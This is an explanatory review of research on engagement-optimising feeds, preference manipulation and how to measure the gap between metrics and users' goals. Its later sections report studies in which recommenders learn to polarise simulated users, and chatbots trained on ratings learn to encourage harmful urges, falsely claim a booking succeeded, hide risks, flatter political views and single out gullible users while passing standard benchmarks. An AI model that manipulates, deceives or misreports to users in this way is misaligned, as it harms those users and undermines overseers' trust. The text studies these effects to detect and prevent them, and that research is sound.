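In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that aims only to make users happy would still replace its starting feed with the equivalent of chips, because it takes longer sessions as a sign that people are enjoying themselves. Unlike a restaurant, it doesn't know what it is serving. People who regret an evening online may suspect that the company was after advertising money, and perhaps it was, but the model doesn't depend on that motive. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in written by an altruist would make the same mistake if it reordered the feed using the same data.

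A system that maximises engagement tends to put more thumbnails on a screen than is best for the user. A longer menu is more likely to include something good, but it is also more likely to catch the user's impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of doing so, a screen of ten has a 65% chance. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct an opposite case, in which a longer menu makes the user better off and shortens the session because a user who is wary of getting sucked in becomes choosier.

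How far an operator can be excused for misreading its users' clicks depends on what else it could find out. It could interrupt the feed with a suggested break. Users who still want to watch will carry on, while those held only by impulse will tend to leave, so a large drop in viewing suggests that much of it was impulsive. The operator could also switch on autoplay. If this lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. A fall in visitor numbers can be another sign of impulsive viewing if the remaining visitors are staying longer.

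Asking users how they feel can mislead even when the survey has no error. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p exceeds q, and eventually rises if q exceeds p. In the chips feed, p is 2/3 and q is 4/5. By their formula, the student is least satisfied after sessions of five or six videos, and satisfaction rises with session length beyond that. An analyst who found this pattern might conclude that the feed was serving the student well, although the student was much better off with the starting feed. Surveys therefore have to compare satisfaction between feeds as well as between long and short sessions.

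An operator that sees only session lengths can therefore, in good faith, serve content that users keep consuming but would rather not. But if it sees users leave at every suggested break and then removes the breaks, it knows that it is keeping them there against their wishes.

### Why impulses fill the data

The platform in the two-selves model comes across moreish content because such content happens to lengthen sessions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives reasons to expect this routinely. Lerman uses "functional misalignment" to mean a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise and the human goals that predicting it is supposed to serve. Lerman calls the mismatch functional, not intended, because the system does what its engineers built it to do.

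Lerman proposes three mechanisms:

- Observability: impulsive reactions are faster and more frequent than considered ones, and more alike from one person to the next. They are easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns them best.
- Feedback loops: what people do becomes training data, which changes what the algorithm shows them and so what they do next. Small early differences can grow very large.
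- Collective effects: across millions of users, the same process amplifies anger, envy and hostility between groups, and the result is polarisation that nobody set out to cause.

If this is right, more data on what people do won't help, and neither will predicting it more accurately. A feed that perfectly predicted what the student watches at midnight would be no better for their sleep.

Lerman offers a framework and a research agenda but tests neither, and the evidence Lerman assembles is uneven. The MusicLab experiment, published by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in 2006, supports the feedback mechanism. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier participants' downloads. A few songs dominated, but which ones varied widely between identical groups, and a song's quality, measured separately, was a poor guide to its success. MusicLab had no personalised feed, however,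 so it can't show that algorithms favour impulsive clicks. Lerman cites an audit of Twitter on that point, and accepts that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health. The observability mechanism is the easiest to check, because it fails if impulsive reactions are no more predictable than considered ones.

### Can users retrain the feed?

A user who dislikes what an algorithm recommends could stop engaging with it and wait for the recommendations to change. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses how much of a burden this places on the user. The paper models the situation as a game between users and an algorithm that maximises engagement. Each user has a deliberative self, which decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and an impulsive self, which determines for how long. The algorithm infers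 the user's type from these decisions and chooses the next item accordingly.

One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Once the singer comes on, the listener stays for a long time, so the algorithm gets more engagement by playing more of the singer's songs. To get calm music, the listener has to reject those songs often enough that the algorithm can expect more engagement from calm music. Each time, they give up something they would have enjoyed.

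If enough other listeners want calm music too, the algorithm may offer it anyway. If most of them want the singer, it comes down to how far ahead the listener looks. Let a recommendation of the singer be worth r₁ to them and one of calm music r₂, which is larger, and let them discount each later recommendation by a factor γ. Accepting the singer every time is worth r₁/(1 − γ). Refusing once, and getting calm music from then on, is worth γr₂/(1 − γ). Refusing pays only if γ is greater than r₁/r₂. Shirali writes this as a minimum horizon, which is roughly the number of recommendations the listener has to take into account:

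1/(1 − γ) > r₂/(r₂ − r₁)

If calm music is worth 10 to a listener and the singer is worth 5, the listener has to look more than two recommendations ahead, or more than ten if the singer is worth 9. Listeners who look far enough ahead lose only a fixed amount, however long they use the service. The others give in every time, and Shirali concludes that the algorithm then aligns them to its own objective.

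A small button for signalling disinterest would help, because the listener could send the message without giving up all of the enjoyment of the singer. If the effort of clicking it, c, is small enough, the minimum horizon becomes (r₂ − kr₁ + c)/(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ is the singer's value to the listener, r₂ is the value of calm music, and k is the time calm music holds the listener divided by the time the singer does. If the singer is worth 9, calm music is worth 10, the singer holds the listener twice as long, and the effort of clicking is 0.5, the minimum falls from ten recommendations to six.

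These figures probably overstate how well real users can steer the algorithm. Shirali assumes that people know exactly what each kind of item is worth to them, but someone who has never asked whether the videos are worth watching can't start to steer. Shirali also assumes that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves.

### Which self should count?

This analysis sides with the deliberative self, whose preferences Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat as the user's actual ones. The chips feed looks bad in the table because the two extra videos count as a pure loss. If the student gets more than 1 unit of enjoyment from each, and that enjoyment counts, the extra videos leave the student better off. A theorem about engagement can't settle whether it should count.

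There are good reasons to trust behaviour. Someone who spends an hour on a feed gives up an hour of something else, whereas telling a researcher that you prefer documentaries requires no sacrifice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as the final target, but even they call the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences "wildly successful" and credit it as the bedrock of modern economics.

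Critics also can't tell from the viewing record alone which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), as described by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, showed that behaviour can't distinguish a sensible account of what a person wants from an absurd one that fits equally well, such as that the person is trying to get the opposite of what they want. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who infers wants from choices has to assume something about how people err. If we say the student watched because they wanted to, we assume they made no error. To say they watched although they wanted to stop, we have to assume a particular error, and we need evidence for it from outside the viewing record.

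A designer who hides the funny videos at eleven, on behalf of the student's better self, is also being paternalistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, a person who claims authority over some part of her life denies that anyone else may control it unless she authorises them to. The designer has taken that control without asking the student.

Choices are better evidence of what people want when they take effort or money, but many clicks take neither. When the next video starts by itself, watching it takes no effort and stopping does. Opening the app, paying for a subscription or installing a blocker tells us more. In the two-selves model, users open the app only when the visit is worth it overall, so that decision is reliable evidence of what they want, but what they do once the app is open is not. This supports much of the case for revealed preference.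 As long as users foresee how long they will stay, a bad feed can deprive them of a better one but can't leave them worse off than having no feed at all.

The charge of paternalism applies to autoplay as well as to a cut-off, since the operator already decides whether the next video starts by itself. And a student who sets their own cut-off on a Sunday afternoon has authorised it.

Philosophers have long asked whether the Sunday self has the better claim. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the question an influential form in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt uses "first-order desire" for a desire to do something and "second-order desire" for a desire to have a certain desire. For example, a doctor might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it.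 Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a "second-order volition" when the person wants the desire in question to be the one that moves them to act.

Frankfurt describes three addicts. One wishes the craving did not move him, and can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered the matter. The third is delighted with his condition. Three guitar students could differ in the same way while watching the same compilation of falling guitarists until midnight. The first wishes the videos had no such pull, the second has never thought about it, and the third is glad to be someone who laughs at them. Their viewing records are identical, but only the first student is watching against their own will.

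Frankfurt's account explains why clicks can't settle what a person wants, but it doesn't prove that the calmer self is right. The Pomona notes raise two doubts. The first is that second-order desires may not always be what a person really wants. A student brought up to think comedy a waste of time might wish away a perfectly good source of pleasure. The second is that a desire about desires might itself need approval from a higher one, so it is unclear why we should stop at the second order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt answered this second worry first by appealing to "decisive commitments" and later to "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance. But a feed that wore down the student's resistance over several months would also leave them satisfied in this sense. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same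 difficulty for AI systems in general. If preferences exist at several levels, it is unclear which has authority, and a system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences could do well by changing what people come to want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to avoid the contest between selves. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and some values can't be weighed on a single scale, so there may be no fact about which option a person prefers. Asking what the person would want if better informed helps if the student learns that late nights are ruining their playing, but not if the student's values simply change, because the new preferences are then no better informed than the old. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore hold an AI system to the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, recognises that their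 values can take priority over an immediate request, and leaves hard choices to them. They argue that chatbot training already works somewhat like this, since raters judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

The case for judging a system by the standards of its role is more persuasive for assistants than for feeds. People broadly agree on what a good assistant does, but a video feed might exist to help people find information or to entertain them, and a feed meant for entertainment has no duty to ask when its users want to sleep. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, and the company would presumably argue that its feed is for entertainment.

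Defenders of revealed preference need to show that people make the same choices when stopping is as easy as going on. If most students who are offered a free eleven o'clock cut-off turn it down, or try it for a week and switch it off, late viewing starts to look like what they want. Critics need to show, with more than a regretful survey answer, that the calmer judgement is the student's own and not a researcher's taste, that it survives a few weeks of living by it, and that the student will give something up to act on it, perhaps by paying for the cut-off. The answer may well differ between users, just as Kleinberg and colleagues remark that some people find nuts a problem and others don't.

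## Can a system learn to change its users so that it scores better?

In the two-selves model, the guitar student's tastes stay the same throughout. Real people's tastes change, partly in response to what they watch. A feed that can raise its score by finding videos the student likes may therefore also be able to raise it by making the student's tastes easier to satisfy.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) notes that a recommender can do well by manipulating users into more predictable preferences instead of catering to their existing tastes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

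### Three evenings

Suppose a feed can show the student either a chord lesson or a video about a feud between two guitarists. The student watches six minutes of any lesson. They have never heard of the guitarists, so they watch only two minutes of the first feud video. In that time they learn who is suing whom, and after that they watch nine minutes of every feud video.

| Evening | Minutes if the feed shows lessons | Minutes if the feed shows the feud |
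|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 18 | 20 |

A system that maximises only the next evening's viewing picks the lesson on the first evening, because the student would watch it for six minutes and the feud for only two. The student's tastes stay the same, so the system makes the same choice on the second and third evenings. A system that maximises the total over three evenings starts with the feud, losing four minutes on the first evening but gaining three on each of the other two.

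Nobody has to tell the system that it can cultivate an interest in lawsuits. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, commonly estimates the value of an action like this:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

In this equation, s is what the system has recorded about the student, a is the video it shows, r is the minutes watched, and s′ is the record afterwards. The last term is the value of the best next action, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later minutes count. During training the system sometimes shows the feud by chance. If γ is above about 0.76, the extra minutes watched on later evenings outweigh the minutes lost at the start, so the system's estimated value for opening with the feud becomes higher than for opening with the lesson. The system then opens with the feud more often for anyone with a similar record, and so learns to cause a preference shift without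 containing any description of one.

If γ is zero, the system has no incentive to start the feud, but it will still exploit one. Once a friend has told the student about the lawsuit, the feud earns nine minutes on any evening instead of six, so the short-sighted feed switches to it too.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version for users who can change once and never change back. If the system can get more reward per step, on average, from the changed user than it ever could from the unchanged one, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user. This holds however much reward the system loses in making the change, because the higher average eventually makes up for the loss.

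Keeping every feed's horizon short would not prevent all harmful influence, because some influence raises the score at once and lowers it later. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust, so a system with a longer horizon has more incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

### How a hidden incentive comes back

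A company may also wrongly think its system is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A feed can do this by changing what its users like, or by driving away users whose behaviour is hard to predict. An algorithm has an incentive to do this whenever it would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm behaves as though it weren't there, but a small change to the training can make the algorithm act on it.

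In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point at the next step. The discount factor γ is set to zero, which means only immediate reward counts, so the agent should always defect. Under ordinary training, it did.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to cooperate a lot scored well because it collected the points its earlier cooperation had earned, so the outer loop copied it. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, although no learner's own training gave any weight to the future. A company that A/B-tests short-sighted feeds for months and keeps the one with the best retention may be running the same kind of outer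 loop.

The incentive sometimes reappeared even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, an agent using Q-learning (the method based on the formula above) with γ set to zero cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its actions usually cooperates right after cooperating, so it credits the current action with a point the previous one earned.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. This worked well in the simple tests but not in a simulated news site, where showing an article always made readers more interested in its topic and satisfied readers came back more often. There, the outer loop produced more accurate recommenders, but also faster and larger changes in readers' interests. Among equally accurate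 recommenders, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than those trained the ordinary way only when they were right over 60% of the time, so a trial with a weak model could miss the problem. Some drift was certain because the researchers had built it into the simulated readers, so the finding is that the outer loop increases drift.

### Simulated users who can be moved

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering as manipulating users' opinions through recommendations in order to increase long-term engagement. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change users. This test doesn't require knowing what the system or its makers intended, but nobody can train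 a real feed on users whom recommendations can't change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied this with simulated users. Their recommender made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earned a point for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on research into polarisation, they made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles each time the recommender showed them one from the other side.

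With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. By the second half these users were more left-wing than before, and the system showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not shift centrists' views, because doing so would not have raised its score. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were absent from its training.

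The tampering gained the recommender surprisingly little. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because retraining kept leading to the tampering policy when a safer one would have done almost as well. The same result could reassure an operator, since it suggests that banning the tampering might reduce rewards very little.

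Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, ask whether an operator could detect such effects before releasing a new recommender. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model infers each user's changing preferences, predicts the next choice, adds that choice to the record and repeats. This lets them forecast how people would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

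The forecasts need a standard of comparison. The paper uses two, the preferences that users started with and the "natural" ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. It then values everything users consumed by each standard:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
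| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but with content its users would originally have thought worthless. A penalty for shifting users' preferences fixed this but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, which it may be for the users, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

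These figures come from a simulation in which the researchers knew the users' true preferences. The model that had to infer those preferences from past choices ranked the long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty in the same order as the true preferences did. But the simulation was bound to reward manipulation, because the researchers made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them, and so it assumes the part of Russell's claim that most needs evidence.

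### Chatbots that find the users worth misleading

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a list of articles does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
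|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels a harmful urge and gives high ratings for encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, change the subject or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

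The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

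Most people don't reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers reduced the share of susceptible users in the therapy conversations to 2%. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with those users and well with everyone else. It could identify the susceptible users because it had notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

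The chatbot could learn to target susceptible users without the word "gullible" in the notes. In a further test, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue to which users were susceptible was their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned even faster to target those who liked red. When the opening messages were also identical, it had to infer during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

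Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped. For the booking conversations, the researchers explicitly told this filter that users couldn't see the tool's error messages and that hiding an error was deception. The chatbot stopped lying about having bought the ticket, but it talked users out of wanting one instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

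The developer would not have caught the problem with standard tests either. The chatbots often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as before training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the therapy chatbot stayed about as harmful. When the researchers gave the chatbot a private space to reason, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

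Williams and colleagues call most of this "feedback gaming" rather than preference shift, because the chatbot exploits flaws in how people rate replies and doesn't lastingly change what they value. The advice conversations are the most similar to the three evenings. The chatbot's first message makes the user more likely to try the harmful thing, the user has a good time, and they give the next reply a higher rating because they are in a good mood. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

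The raters were also models instructed to behave like susceptible people, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how common such people are. Later work has used human participants. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Sabour and colleagues gave chatbot advisers a hidden objective and found that participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, although they still rated the advisers as helpful. This is good evidence that a chatbot can move people without their ratings revealing it. But the researchers supplied the objective, so the result doesn't show that training on ratings would lead a chatbot to do the same. The paper also cites a study of 10,101 people in which the frequency of a model's attempts at manipulation did not reliably predict their success.

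### Has a real feed made its users more predictable?

Russell's claim holds for a deployed feed only if three conditions are met. The feed's training must give weight to later engagement, at least through an outer loop. The content it shows must change people's tastes. Changing those tastes must also raise the feed's score more than catering to the tastes people already have.

Some recommenders are trained to increase later engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a working recommender that learns from early signs of whether users will stay, including how far they follow a "rabbit hole" of related items. In A/B tests, it raised both engagement and retention. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an app whose recommender forecasts how strong a listening habit each item will create. It also raised engagement in repeated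 tests. Its engineers meant to form habits, which they believed would satisfy listeners in the long run, so any change in listeners would have been intended.

Evidence that a feed has changed people's tastes is much harder to get. A 2026 field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that engagement stayed higher after a campaign on a video platform ended. The campaign may have changed what people wanted, or the recommender may have learned more about their existing tastes from how they reacted to it. The paper favours the second explanation because the platform kept showing people more videos from related categories, but it can't fully rule out a change in demand.

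Russell's claim is hard to test for the same reason. If a feed predicts the student better in June than in January, it may have made the student's tastes simpler, or it may just have more data. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare similar people whom the platform had assigned to different recommenders, and test their tastes outside the feed. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable preference influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

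The simulations can't fill this gap, because their designers built them with users who could be changed. They do show that ordinary training methods will learn to change users if doing so raises the score. Russell is therefore right about what long-horizon training rewards, but it remains a conjecture that the feeds people use have made them more predictable. Predictability may not even be the trait that raises the score. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarised its simulated users because polarised users clicked more.

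### Which version of the user should count?

Even if somebody did measure a shift in users' preferences, we would still have to decide whether it was bad. The obvious standard, what the user wants, gives more than one answer because the user wanted different things before and after.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates this with Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now values each conspiracy video at −100, and the converted Bob values each at +100. Showing nothing of the kind is worth 0. If the system shows three videos and the first one converts him, there are three ways to add up the result:

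- By Bob's feelings at the time, it is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.
- By his original preferences, it is −300.
- By his final preferences, it is +300.

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly judge outcomes by the sum of the user's feelings at the time, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. By that standard, converting Bob is right. Judging by his final preferences favours converting him even more strongly, because his original preferences then don't count at all.

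Serving the original Bob's preferences can trap people, although it looks safer. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry that assistants could slow moral change across whole societies by holding everyone to their past values. Acting on someone's original preferences can also lead them to abandon those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that helps him achieve this ambition makes him permanently unhappy.

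We can't tell from Bob's payoffs alone which standard is right. If the payoffs were the same but the system recommended jazz instead of conspiracy videos, and Bob loathed jazz until he had listened to it properly, many people would be glad that the system persisted.

The paper compares eight objectives and finds a serious flaw in each. The most cautious one permits an action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system often has to do nothing, because the two versions of him disagree about everything it might show. *Constructive Alignment* would instead cap how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences compared with a baseline. The system could then show Bob some jazz, but the cap would limit jazz and conspiracy theories in the same way, and somebody would have to choose the baseline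 and the size of the cap.

### Taking away the reason to change people

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. They propose giving the system no reward for changing the delicate part, rather than trying to define which changes would be good.

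An action can raise reward along several causal paths. The feud video adds minutes directly, when the student watches it, and indirectly, by making the student care about feuds. A path-specific objective counts the direct effect but not the effect of changing the student's preferences. To calculate it, the designers score each action as if the student's interests had developed as they would under some default, such as random recommendations or no change. If the interests stay fixed, three evenings of the feud give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 minutes and three lessons give 18, so even a system with a long horizon shows the lessons.

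The paper's example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The path-specific agent scores the short route as though the person were still there, which makes it worthless, so it takes the long one. This objective removes the motive for causing the harm, but the agent can still benefit from it. The agent will take the short route if the person falls in for some other reason, or if it pushes them in by accident, as sometimes happens in a version where the agent makes random moves.

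Farquhar and colleagues then reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, since the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because each reader kept seeing the same topics. The remedy is safe only if the delicate part is what the paper calls stable, meaning that unintended influence seldom does harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but add that stability is hard to prove.

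Experiments alone can't measure these path-specific effects beyond a single step, so a designer needs a simulation of the users or further assumptions about them. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that anyone can yet model how preferences would develop without the feed. If the designer freezes the model of a user's preferences, a guitar student who takes up the bass will keep getting guitar lessons. Updating the model from the student's behaviour solves that, but also adds any interests the feed has created.

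The designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected readers' interests but not their loyalty to the site, because they assumed that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. But a video feed can also keep people coming back by forming a habit they would rather not have, and a path-specific objective that leaves loyalty unprotected would still reward the feed for forming that habit.

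## How can the gap between the metric and users' goals be measured?

Viewing time alone can't show that a feed has drifted from what users want, because it rises both when the videos get better and when they get harder to stop watching. Researchers need a second measurement to compare it with. Nobody can observe users' reflective preferences, so this second measurement is always a substitute for them. Researchers have tried at least five substitutes, and the results often disagree.

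### Asking about one post at a time

The simplest method is to show someone a post and ask about it. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube has asked what they thought of a video. The company can then compare the average rating with how much people engaged. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop at which staff from seven large platforms shared their experience with such surveys. One advantage of surveys is that a platform can ask a random sample of users, whereas a small minority often produces most of the likes and comments.

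Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Several people at the workshop had found that users answer significantly differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5, because "worth your time" is a low bar for a short video. YouTube's solution was a scale with one bad option and four good ones, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

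A user's ratings of single items also don't determine how they would rate the whole evening. The guitar student could honestly rate each of forty one-minute clips as worth watching and still regret spending forty minutes on them.

Platforms also ask users about their whole experience, but the answers change very little. When Facebook switched to ranking by "meaningful social interactions", a test found that the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Broader measures such as well-being typically shift by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, a company needs roughly 6,300 people in each group, and for a shift of 0.01 it needs about 157,000. So a small trial that finds no effect on well-being is weak evidence that there is none.

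### Having people build the feed

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked people to decide what to leave out, which rating posts one by one doesn't require. The researchers, at the University of Maryland, had a final sample of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who got news from social media.

In a survey, each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage significantly more with those sources.

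In the hour-long interview that followed, each participant picked one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative), described what that person's feed should be like, and built it from fifteen posts. Kim and colleagues compared each feed with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. They used rank-biased overlap, which scores how similar two rankings are and gives most weight to the top places. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than randomly assembled feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. Participants talked most about balance and accuracy, and less about entertainment.

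Four people built something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the task as a company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. The feed a person builds therefore reflects what they know as well as what they want.

The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people with a gap make sense of it and excluded the four who didn't have one. The invented users are a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues used them so that participants would feel less pressure to look good, but people may choose a more wholesome feed for a stranger than they want themselves. However, participants had allocated coins for themselves, and those allocations matched the feeds they built more closely than they matched the engagement feed. The engagement feed was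 also a crude comparison, because it reflected what other people had clicked on, whereas a real feed would have adapted to the person using it.

### Offering people a limit

Participants give up nothing when they hand out coins or arrange posts for a stranger. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people will act on their calmer judgement even when they have to give something up. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

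A randomly chosen group could set a daily limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people who reached a limit couldn't immediately override it. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits.

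Allcott and colleagues think that 22 minutes understates the problem because using these apps is habit-forming, so overuse today adds to use tomorrow. To test this, they paid another random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using an economic model that includes this habit effect, they estimate that self-control problems lead people to use the apps for 48 minutes a day more than they would have chosen in advance, which is 31% of their use.

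Individuals vary widely around that average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than a hundred minutes for 13%. They estimate that these problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of the benefit to users of a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a product and still be much better off with it.

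Allcott and colleagues' surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched the screen time they said was ideal, and the researchers expect that the limits would have had less effect without this help. How many people use a control depends heavily on how a company presents it. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. It is hard to infer a settled preference from either figure. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' study had volunteered for research on phone use, though the estimated problem grew when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the country's population. The study's data also predate the boom in short videos.

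The experiment didn't vary the ranking, so the 31% doesn't measure how much use engagement ranking has created. The six apps also included web browsers, where people can waste time without any feed.

### Paying for an app to disappear

In the two-selves model, opening an app is good evidence that the visit is better than the alternative, as long as users foresee how long they will stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) find in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that the alternative gets worse when everybody else is on the app, which weakens this argument.

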